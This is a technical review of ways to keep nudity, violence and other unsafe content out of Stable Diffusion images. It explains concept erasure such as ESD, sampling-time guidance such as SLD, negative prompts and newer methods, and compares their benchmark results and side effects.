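# Preference training, concept erasure and sampling-time guidance for keeping unsafe content out of generated images

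## How image generators produce unsafe pictures and how suppression is measured

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is a family of diffusion models that anyone can download and run. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits the prompt remains. Their developers trained them on captioned images gathered in bulk from the web, including pornography, gore and hateful material. The models can produce similar images, sometimes for people who did not ask for them.

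The simplest defences sit outside the model. A list of banned words can block a prompt, and a classifier can withhold a finished image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *AlignGuard* that anyone with a copy of the model can switch these filters off. Researchers have therefore tried to change what the model draws by training it to prefer safe images, erasing a concept from its weights (the numbers a network learns in training), or steering each image away from the concept during generation. These methods all work on the same few parts of the model.

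### From a prompt to a picture

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling pictures. The training program takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets how much noise is added to the image. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step number and the caption $c$, and outputs the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, an estimate of the added noise $\epsilon$. Training lowers the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$, averaged over images, noise samples and steps. A network that predicts the noise well can also remove it, so it can generate pictures starting from pure noise.

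Running the diffusion process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced it by first training an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. One compresses an image into a much smaller array, called the latent, and the other restores the image from it. The diffusion process then runs entirely on latents. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions.

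1. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The sampler, the program that runs the loop, fills a latent with random noise.
3. The denoising network takes in the latent, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise.
4. The sampler subtracts a part of that noise and hands the slightly cleaner latent back to step 3. Around 50 rounds are typical.
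5. The decoder turns the final latent into pixels in one pass.

The early rounds set the broad composition and the late ones fill in detail, so an intervention that starts late can change a picture's texture but has little effect on its layout.

The words enter the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network. Each such layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

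where the queries $Q$ come from the image features and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, each through its own matrix of learned weights; $d$ is the length of a query. For every position in the latent, the layer compares that position's query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and the position receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those shares. With the prompt "a red coat on a chair", the positions that are turning into a coat will mostly take up the values for "red" and "coat". The key and value matrices are the only place in the layer where text comes in, which makes them a natural target for anyone who wants a word to stop having its usual effect.

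### Classifier-free guidance

A plain prompted prediction tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the remedy that nearly all of these systems now use. During training they replaced the conditioning input at random with an empty one, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

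$$\text{prediction} = e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the image, and the guidance scale $s$ sets how far to go along it. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the formula gives back the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 the sampler overshoots. Suppose that for one number in the latent the empty prediction is 0.20 and the prompted one 0.30; a scale of 7.5 then gives 0.95, well outside the range between the two. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images at the expense of variety among them. (They write the rule as $(1+w)\,e_{\text{prompt}} - w\,e_{\text{empty}}$, which is the same thing with $s = 1 + w$, so scales from different papers can be off by one.)

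The formula only needs a direction between two predictions, and text can define that direction. Replacing the empty prompt with a negative prompt such as "nudity" pushes the image away from nudity. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a separate term for the same purpose, and one of the main erasure methods trains a model to imitate predictions steered away from a concept.

### Why unsafe content is within reach

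Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a public collection of image-text pairs scraped from the web. The first round of training used 2.32 billion English pairs. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION's creators tagged images that might be inappropriate but left them in to support safety research, and that Stable Diffusion's developers did not exclude the tagged images from training either.

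The associations in such data carry over into the model. Schramowski and colleagues searched the dataset for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each country from the same prompt template, without asking for nudity. More than 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%.

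This is also why banning words does so little. Schramowski and colleagues ran their benchmark's prompts through an automatic toxicity scorer, which rated only 1.5% of them toxic, yet detectors flagged 39% of the resulting images. Toxic text can also produce safe images. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 500 highly toxic sentences from the message board 4chan, in which human annotators judged only 23% of the images unsafe. Many of the sentences were opinions, which gave the model little to draw.

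Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, with modest results. Chen and colleagues counted about 2% fewer unsafe images from version 2.1 than from 1.4 across four prompt sets. Liu and colleagues measured almost the same rate of flagged images for 2.1 (35%) as for 1.5 (36%) on the benchmark of Schramowski and colleagues. This may be partly because the filter targeted only sexual content, while the benchmarks cover much more. The text encoder had also learned from other data, which the filter did not cover.

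### What counts as unsafe

The Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark uses a definition of inappropriate content that Schramowski and colleagues took from earlier work on dataset documentation: content that, viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". They divided this content into hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They then chose 26 keywords describing these seven categories and searched for each on Lexica, a website that stores pictures made with Stable Diffusion together with the users' prompts. They collected up to 250 prompts per keyword, and 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates. Many of the prompts look innocent because the search matched pictures rather than words.

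Other prompt sets divide unsafe content differently. Unsafe Diffusion has 932 human-written prompts in five categories. CoProV2, which Liu and colleagues generated with a language model, has 23,690 pairs of an unsafe prompt and a safe rewording, built from 723 harmful concepts in I2P's seven categories. Chen and colleagues found I2P's category labels inconsistent and relabelled the material under nudity, violence and horror. Results for "unsafe content" on two sets can therefore reflect different mixes of pictures, and a method that does well on nudity may have a good average because the set contains a lot of nudity.

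### Where each approach acts

Preference training changes the model's weights using pairs of images. Diffusion-DPO, the usual method for this purpose, makes the safe image in each pair more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Concept erasure also changes the weights, but it starts from the name of a concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) does this through further training, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a formula to rewrite cross-attention matrices. Sampling-time guidance, which includes SLD and negative prompts, leaves the weights unchanged and is applied each time the sampling loop runs.

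Researchers do not use these names consistently. Chen and colleagues classify SLD and negative prompts as concept erasure, calling them "post-hoc correction". In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) group methods by the component they act on: the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the denoising network.

Methods that change weights often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. The trainer freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. If $W$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, the update has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers to learn. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After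 training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W$, and the merged model is as fast as the original. Liu and colleagues trained one LoRA of rank 4 for each category of harm and combined them into a single LoRA.

### Measuring how much gets through

The most common measure of suppression is the inappropriate probability (IP), the share of generated images that automatic detectors flag as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. Q16 detects many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet detects exposed body parts, of which the researchers counted only genitalia. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an IP of 0.39 overall, ranging from 0.34 for harassment and illegal activity to 0.52 for shocking images.

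Q16 is conservative and flags some harmless images, so IP stays above zero even when a generator produces nothing unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate of the combined detectors at roughly 0.09, and Liu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.06 on harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. When two methods both score below about 0.1, the difference between them may be due more to detector error than to the pictures.

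Detectors' labels also differ from people's and from one another's. Chen and colleagues had three annotators label 8,015 images and used the majority vote to check four detectors. NudeNet was right about nudity in about 82% of cases. For horror, a detector that puts yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model found 95% of the images people marked, while another, trained specifically to detect unsafe images, found 16%. Chen and colleagues used the vision-language detector for their own comparison, so their figures are not on the same scale as the IP figures in other papers.

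They also report the erasure proportion, which is the number of unsafe images from the original model minus the number from the altered one, divided by the original model's number. For example, a fall in IP from 0.39 to 0.13 is an erasure proportion of two thirds. The value is negative if the altered model produces more unsafe images than the original.

The usual measure of resistance to deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce the forbidden content. An adversarial prompt is one that a person or an optimisation program has worded to draw out that content despite the safeguard. Some papers instead report the defence success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, so a higher value is safer.

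### Measuring what happens to everything else

A generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would never produce an unsafe image, so papers also test the altered model on harmless prompts, usually captions from COCO. Four measures recur in these tests.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features, and each batch is then summarised by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

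$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower values are better. Small batches inflate the value, sometimes by a large amount. Schramowski and colleagues report 14.43 for unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 images, while Liu and colleagues report 69.77 for the very similar version 1.5 with 3,000 captions. Only values from the same experiment are comparable.

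CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, maps the picture and the prompt to vectors in the same space, and the score rises with the similarity of the two vectors. Schramowski and colleagues instead report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.

LPIPS compares two images using features that a trained network extracts from them, and is low when they look alike. Whether a low or high value is better depends on which images are compared. When the original and altered models receive the same harmless prompt, a low LPIPS between their images means that the alteration changed little. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of their model's outputs to check that it still produced varied pictures, so a higher value was better.

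TIFA breaks a prompt into questions. For "two red apples on a plate", the questions would be whether there are apples, how many there are, what colour they are and whether they are on a plate. A question-answering model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. TIFA can therefore detect a missing object or a wrong count that a single similarity score may miss.

### The models under test

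Much of the evidence comes from two models released in 2022, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Schramowski and colleagues used version 1.4, as did Chen and colleagues in their 2025 comparison of 13 methods. Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on version 1.5. Using the same models keeps new results comparable with old ones, but it doesn't show how well a method works on generators with a different design.

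Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no separate cross-attention layers, so a method built around those layers must be reworked before it can run on them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the older denoising network with a transformer. In that model and in the FLUX family, which includes FLUX.1, text and image tokens sit in one sequence and attend to one another through joint self-attention. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, avoids the problem by retraining only the text encoder, a part that old and new designs both have.

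## The case for steering each image as it is sampled

Guidance during sampling adjusts the noise predictions, which every diffusion model produces, whatever its architecture. Someone who operates a generator for others can therefore add guidance to a finished model without training anything. To ban another subject, the operator adds a word to a text list, and the change applies from the next image. The operator can also set the strength of the guidance separately for each request. Schramowski and colleagues give the example of a professional artist and a four-year-old child, who need different limits. With guidance, one copy of the model can serve both, while a change to the weights imposes one definition of "unsafe" on everyone who uses that copy.

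Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, add that a generator can steer away from ugly material only because it has learned what such material looks like. They would rather use that knowledge than rely on filtering the training data, because what is acceptable varies by place and over time.

### Negative prompts

The simplest version needs no new code, because most samplers already accept a negative prompt. It takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

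$$\text{prediction} = e_{\text{neg}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{neg}})$$

Each prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that three of them each control one trait of the picture: nudity, bare shoulders (which also appear in harmless pictures) and scenery. The empty prompt gives 0 for all three, the user's prompt gives 1 for all three, and the guidance scale is 7.5. The negative prompt "nudity" gives a high value for nudity, a medium value for bare shoulders and 0 for scenery.

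| Trait | $e_{\text{prompt}}$ | $e_{\text{neg}}$ | Ordinary guidance | With the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trait | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Shared trait | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.25 |
| Scenery | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The unsafe trait loses all of its amplification, though the prompt still pulls weakly towards it. The scenery is unaffected. The shared trait loses more than 40% of its strength, even though nobody objected to bare shoulders. Rearranging the formula shows where this loss comes from:

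$$e_{\text{neg}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{neg}}) = \big[e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}})\big] - (s-1)(e_{\text{neg}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

The part in square brackets is ordinary guidance. The rest is a push away from the negative prompt, with a strength of $s - 1$, here 6.5. The user's prompt doesn't appear in this second part, so even a request for a mountain lake gets the push. The operator can't set the strength of the push separately, because raising $s$ to make images follow their prompts more closely also strengthens the push.

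Users also want to write their own negative prompts. *Civiverse* (2024), a study of how people use open-source image generators, found that many negative prompts list malformed bodies, low resolution, compression artefacts and unwanted nudity. As Schramowski and colleagues point out, users lose this tool when an operator fills the negative prompt with safety terms.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

SLD keeps the empty prompt where it was and adds a third noise prediction, $e_{\text{unsafe}}$, made from a list of unsafe concepts. The default list has 20 terms, among them hate, suicide, nudity, blood, drug use, weapons and cruelty. The sampler then computes

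$$\text{prediction} = e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}} - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(e_{\text{unsafe}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

The safety term $\gamma$ points towards the unsafe concepts, and the minus sign turns the image away from them. The factor $\mu$ decides how much of the term to apply, separately for every number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\!\big(1,\; s_S\,|e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{unsafe}}|\big) & \text{if } e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{unsafe}} < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

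(The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes a cap at 1.) The presets set the safety scale $s_S$ between 200 and 5,000, which is large enough that $\mu$ is usually either 0 or 1. The threshold $\lambda$ determines where it is 1.

In the example above, the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe concept both equal 1 for the unsafe trait, which would make $\mu$ zero. Real predictions are hardly ever exactly equal, so the next table uses 0.995 for the unsafe prediction. It shows the guided values under SLD's four presets, before momentum (explained below) is applied.

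| Trait | $e_{\text{unsafe}}$ | Weak ($\lambda = 0$) | Medium (0.01) and Strong (0.025) | Max ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trait | 0.995 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shared trait | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Scenery | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The Medium and Strong presets remove nearly all of the unsafe trait and leave the shared trait at full strength, which a negative prompt could not do. Weak does not suppress the unsafe trait because the difference of 0.005 is just above its threshold of zero. Max suppresses it but also halves the shared trait, and Schramowski and colleagues note that Max often changes an image about as much as a negative prompt does.

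The threshold protects only traits that the user's prompt calls for more strongly than the unsafe list does. If a harmless prompt gives 0 for the unsafe trait and the unsafe prediction is 1, the difference is −1. That is below every threshold, so all four presets push the value to −7.5, while a negative prompt would push it to −6.5. SLD can therefore alter pictures whose prompts contain nothing unsafe.

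Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up of up to 15 steps the sampler computes the safety term but does not apply it, so that the composition can form first. Momentum strengthens a correction that keeps pointing the same way. The sampler keeps a running average $\nu$ of past safety terms and adds a share $s_m$ of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(e_{\text{unsafe}} - e_{\text{empty}}) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

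If the first part stays constant, the total grows towards $1/(1-s_m)$ times the size of that part, or double at the Strong setting of $s_m = 0.5$. The average builds up during the warm-up, so an image heading towards unsafe content from the start gets a stronger correction once the guidance begins.

Schramowski and colleagues report that the Weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave the nudity in an oil painting. Medium tends to put something like a bikini on a nude figure, and Strong and Max add more clothing, such as a dress.

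### The original results

Schramowski and colleagues tested their own presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the tests were not independent and the model dates from 2022.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale $s_S$ | Momentum share $s_m$ | IP on I2P | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 0.39 | 14.43 |
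| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 0.18 | not reported |
| SLD Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0.29 | 15.81 |
| SLD Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 16.90 |
| SLD Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 18.28 |
| SLD Max | 0 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 18.76 |

The paper concludes that negative prompts suppress less unsafe content than SLD. That is true of SLD's Strong and Max settings, but the negative prompt did much better than Weak and about as well as Medium. At moderate strength, SLD adds control over the side effects, which this measure does not capture. The value for Max is about the same as the detectors' false-positive rate, so the test can't show how much unsafe content was left.

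The remaining failures were concentrated on certain prompts. Without guidance, the worst of 25 I2P prompts can be expected to give a batch in which 96% of the images are flagged. The Strong setting reduced that figure only to 72% and Max to 60%, far less than they reduced the average. Similarly, in the experiment with country names, countries with more nudity before guidance still tended to have more afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52), although Strong cut the average share of nude images over 50 countries from 35% to about 9%, and the share for Japan from over 75% to 12%.

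In the user study, paid annotators compared guided and unguided images made from the prompts of DrawBench, a general test set. Between 62% and 64% of answers rated the guided image at least as good in quality, and between 59% and 61% rated it at least as close to the prompt. These percentages include ties, and the remaining answers, more than a third, favoured the unguided image. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly preferred the guided images, but whether they did depends on the number of ties.

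Brack and colleagues, who include three of SLD's developers, later extended the test to 11 models and more than 1.5 million images. They compared negative prompts with Semantic Guidance (SEGA), a relative of SLD that also adds a separate guidance term. They tuned SEGA to change images about as much as SLD's Strong preset. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the IP fell from 0.38 to 0.16 with negative prompts and to 0.12 with SEGA. SEGA did better on ten of the models and tied on the eleventh. The gap was widest on the two models with the most unsafe output. On one of them, Paella, the IP fell from 0.55 to 0.40 with negative prompts and to 0.27 with SEGA.

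MultiFusion with SEGA had the lowest score, 0.04. It uses the same denoising network as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but has a text encoder that captures meaning better, so this kind of guidance seems to depend heavily on the encoder's quality. The results give less support to the worry that filtering the training data makes a model harder to steer. With SEGA, the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.03 on the sexual prompts, against 0.05 for the unfiltered version 1.4.

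### Cleaning the prompt and checking the unfinished picture

SLD and negative prompts both act on the noise predictions. SAFREE, which Jaehong Yoon and four co-workers introduced in 2024, acts earlier, on the text vectors. As Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, describe it, SAFREE uses the vectors of the unsafe concepts to define a subspace and removes the part of the prompt's vectors that lies inside it. In the simplest case there is a single unsafe direction $u$ of length one, and a token's vector $p$ becomes

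$$p - (p \cdot u)\,u$$

With $u = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $(0, 0.8)$. This removes the part of the token's vector that points in the direction of the unsafe concept and leaves the rest. SAFREE also blends the latents made from the original and cleaned vectors by frequency, which roughly means that it handles coarse shapes and fine detail separately.

Meng and colleagues argue that methods based on text will always miss some prompts, because people can describe the same picture in countless ways. Their own method, Concept Corrector, looks at the picture while it is still forming. The formula for adding noise to an image makes this possible, since the sampler can solve it for the clean image at any step, using the current noise prediction $e$:

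$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;e}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The estimate is blurry at first, but bodies and objects soon become visible. In a run of 50 steps, Concept Corrector decodes the estimate after 10 steps and again after 30, and a vision-language model checks each decoded image for forbidden concepts. If it finds one, the cross-attention layers switch to a replacement text for the remaining steps. For nudity, the replacement is "Covered from neck to toe in clothing".

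After the first check, the switch affects only the positions whose features match the concept's name, which protects the rest of the scene. After the second check, it affects the whole image because few steps remain. When Meng and colleagues removed the restriction to matching positions, the CLIPScore of the corrected nudity images fell from 26.51 to 20.88.

The comparison used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts for nudity and shocking content were the I2P prompts with the highest detector scores, which is why the rates without guidance are so high. The adversarial prompts came from an automated search. The content figures are percentages of images in which a detector found the concept.

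| Method | Nudity | Shocking content | Birds | Nudity, adversarial prompts | CLIPScore on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 61.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 | not reported | 31.73 |
| SLD Max | 3.5 | 42.0 | 64.0 | 9 | 28.91 |
| SAFREE | 14.0 | 43.5 | 73.5 | 47 | 30.89 |
| Concept Corrector | 4.0 | 37.0 | 3.5 | 5 | 30.81 |

SAFREE followed harmless prompts more closely than SLD Max but let through far more nudity, especially on adversarial prompts. Concept Corrector suppressed nudity about as well as SLD Max while degrading results on harmless prompts less. Its advantage was largest on birds, which a vision-language model can easily identify. It was only slightly ahead on shocking content, which is harder to define.

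Timing mattered as much as detection. A single check after 10 steps left nudity in about 12% to 14% of the images, while a single check after 30 steps left it in 40%, because few steps remained for the correction. When Meng and colleagues kept their two checks but used negative guidance instead of the replacement text, nudity remained in 48.5% of the images, compared with 18.5% when negative guidance ran from the first step. Guidance that starts only after a body has appeared mostly fails to remove it, which is a risk for any method that waits for evidence before acting.

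### Steering one region towards a safe alternative

In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) object to treating "sexual content" or "violence" as a single direction. Blood, weapons and fist fights look so different that an average of the three describes none of them well. The paper's method divides each concept into families and gives each family a set of unsafe phrases, safe counterparts and example images. In the family for naked bodies, for example, they pair "naked body" with "clothed body".

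At each step the method first compares the direction in which the prompt pulls the image with the direction of the unsafe concept. If the cosine similarity of the two exceeds a threshold, set between 0.35 and 0.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the guidance switches on and stays on. Attention maps for the phrases and the example images then show which parts of the latent belong to which family, and each position goes to the family that fits it best. Finally, the sampler adds a correction to the ordinary guided prediction:

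$$\text{prediction} = \text{guided prediction} + s_h \sum_f M_f \odot \big(e_{\text{safe},f} - e_{\text{unsafe},f}\big)$$

Here $M_f$ is the mask for family $f$, with values close to zero outside its region. The operator $\odot$ multiplies position by position, and $s_h$ sets the strength. The correction points from the unsafe phrases towards the safe ones, whereas SLD's correction only points away from the unsafe ones.

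Kil and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify each generated image as safe, partly safe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt's subject. The model agreed with human judges on 83% of 328 images, but on only 70% of those for harassment. The main test ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 60 prompts that Q16 ranked most toxic in each of the seven I2P categories. The table gives percentages averaged over the categories.

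| Method | Safe or partly safe | Fully unsafe | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.0 | 63.1 | 1.9 |
| SLD Max | 39.5 | 22.4 | 38.1 |
| SAFREE | 54.5 | 41.9 | 3.6 |
| Spatial guidance | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |

The ranking of the two older methods depends on whether one counts unsafe images or images that lost the subject of the prompt. SLD Max produced about half as many fully unsafe images as SAFREE, but more than a third of its images had lost the subject, rising to 87% on self-harm prompts. A detector that only checks for unsafe content would count these images as successes. An operator who mainly wants to keep harmful pictures off a website might agree, but the person who wrote the prompt would not.

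Spatial guidance produced the most safe or partly safe images and the fewest fully unsafe ones, though it lost the subject more often than SAFREE did. Its share of safe or partly safe images hardly fell when suppressing all seven categories at once (to 73.1%, while SAFREE's fell to 41.9%). Part of the lead may come from tuning, since Kil and colleagues chose the strength and thresholds for each category separately, on small held-out sets. Each category also has only 60 prompts, so one image shifts its score by almost two points. The design also works on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, where the average rose from 41.2% without guidance to 65.0%, compared with 47.9% for SAFREE. Spatial guidance increases the running time to about 5.3 times the original.

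Tests of the method's separate parts support its design. Applying guidance at every step lowered the average to 63.8% and made images from harmless prompts match their captions less well. Merging the families into one direction per concept lowered the average to 67.6%.

### What the guidance fails to recognise

All of these methods leave the model able to draw the forbidden content, so they work only when some step detects the concept. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of Semantic Surgery, a method that looks for words in the prompt that resemble the forbidden concept and subtracts the concept's direction from the text vectors. When the forbidden concept was "mammal", a prompt for a poodle running in a park still produced a poodle, because the two words are not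 similar enough. A weapon could get through in the same way if the user names it by its model.

Their remedy is to look words up in WordNet, a dictionary that groups them by kind, so that a poodle is listed as a dog and a dog as a mammal. This reduced the average score for such evasions from 29.54 to 10.02 on a benchmark of side effects. It also required new safeguards, since a plain lookup would treat the bat in "baseball bat" as an animal. Subtracting a concept can also move its attributes to something else in the scene. When Semantic Surgery removes the car from "a blue car next to a dog", the dog may turn blue.

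Checking the image avoids the problem of wording, but detectors can miss unsafe content too. For shocking content, Meng and colleagues had to tell the vision-language model to look for five more things, such as blood and unusual faces, and detectors still flagged 37% of the images. When they replaced the vision-language model with simpler detectors, including Q16 for shocking content, the figure fell to 24.5%. They also used Q16 to grade the results, so some of that gain is circular. In Kil and colleagues' tests, removing the example images lowered the share of safe or partly safe images for self-harm prompts from 58.3% to 35.0%. Many of those prompts only hint at their subject, so the phrases alone were not enough to detect it.

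Guidance leaves the model able to generate unsafe images, which can also be a weakness. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the direction of SLD's safety term would make the model generate mainly inappropriate images. Anyone who controls the sampling code could do this or delete the term. ESD tries to prevent this by using negative guidance as a training target, so that the suppression becomes part of the weights.

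## The case for erasing concepts from the weights

Erasing a concept from the weights suppresses it without relying on the sampling code. The altered model is an ordinary file that runs in any sampler and generates images as fast as the original.

Erasure also needs little preparation. The method needs only the concept's name and the model itself, so developers don't have to collect images of the concept or pair them with safe counterparts. Filtering the training data and retraining from scratch takes far more computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the I2P prompts, a nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of that model's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The paper's method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reduced version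 1.4's count from 796 to 134 by training it for 1,000 short steps on the single word "nudity".

### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD starts from a description of what the altered model should draw. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces the image $x$, and $P(c|x)$ the probability that this image shows the concept $c$. The altered model should follow

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

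so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose two images are equally likely at first, and the probability of showing the concept is 0.9 for one and 0.01 for the other. With $\eta = 1$ the second image becomes 90 times as likely as the first, and with $\eta = 3$ it becomes 729,000 times as likely.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but sampling only requires their gradients, and a diffusion model already supplies those. Up to a negative factor that depends on the step, its noise prediction is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. Bayes' rule gives $P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x$ removes $P(c)$, which does not depend on the image:

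$$\nabla \log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P(x|c) - \nabla \log P(x)\big]$$

Putting noise predictions in place of the gradients gives the training target:

$$\text{target} = e(x) - \eta\,\big[e(x,c) - e(x)\big]$$

Here $e(x)$ is the original model's prediction with an empty prompt, and $e(x,c)$ is its prediction with the concept's name as the prompt. The difference in brackets is the direction that classifier-free guidance normally amplifies. ESD reverses this direction and trains the model to output the result when the prompt names the concept.

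1. The model in training starts generating an image from the prompt "nudity" and stops partway, which gives a half-finished latent.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the prompt "nudity" and with an empty prompt.
3. The training program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the trained model's own prediction for "nudity" moves closer to the target.

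The effect is stronger than the formula alone implies, because the sampler still applies classifier-free guidance to the model's predictions. In the earlier example, one number in the latent is 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt, so the target with $\eta = 1$ is 0.10. If training reaches that target and leaves the empty prediction unchanged, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives −0.55, compared with 0.95 from the original model. Both values are 0.75 away from the empty prediction, on opposite sides. An ordinary sampler therefore pushes the image away from nudity as strongly as it previously pushed the image towards it, without any safety term in its code.

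The result also depends on which layers the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, so its effect depends mostly on the words in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network. Gandikota and colleagues found that these layers help form the shape of a car even when the prompt does not contain the word "car". They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and ESD-x for an artist's style, which should disappear only when the prompt names the artist. When they erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, traces of it also vanished from images in the style of other painters.

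A small user study supports the use of ESD-x for styles. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was the work of a given artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21 on average. Erasing the artist's style with ESD-x lowered the score to 1.12, while using the artist's name as the target for SLD or a negative prompt gave scores of 2.00 and 2.22. ESD-x also better preserved the styles of untargeted artists, whose imitations scored 2.92, compared with 2.50 for SLD and 2.44 for the negative prompt.

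For nudity, the researchers tested the choice of layers on I2P's sexual prompts. At $\eta = 3$, the inappropriate probability fell from 0.35 to 0.23 with ESD-x and to 0.12 with ESD-u. Raising the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nude images from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on images of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. These results date from 2023 and come from ESD's own developers.

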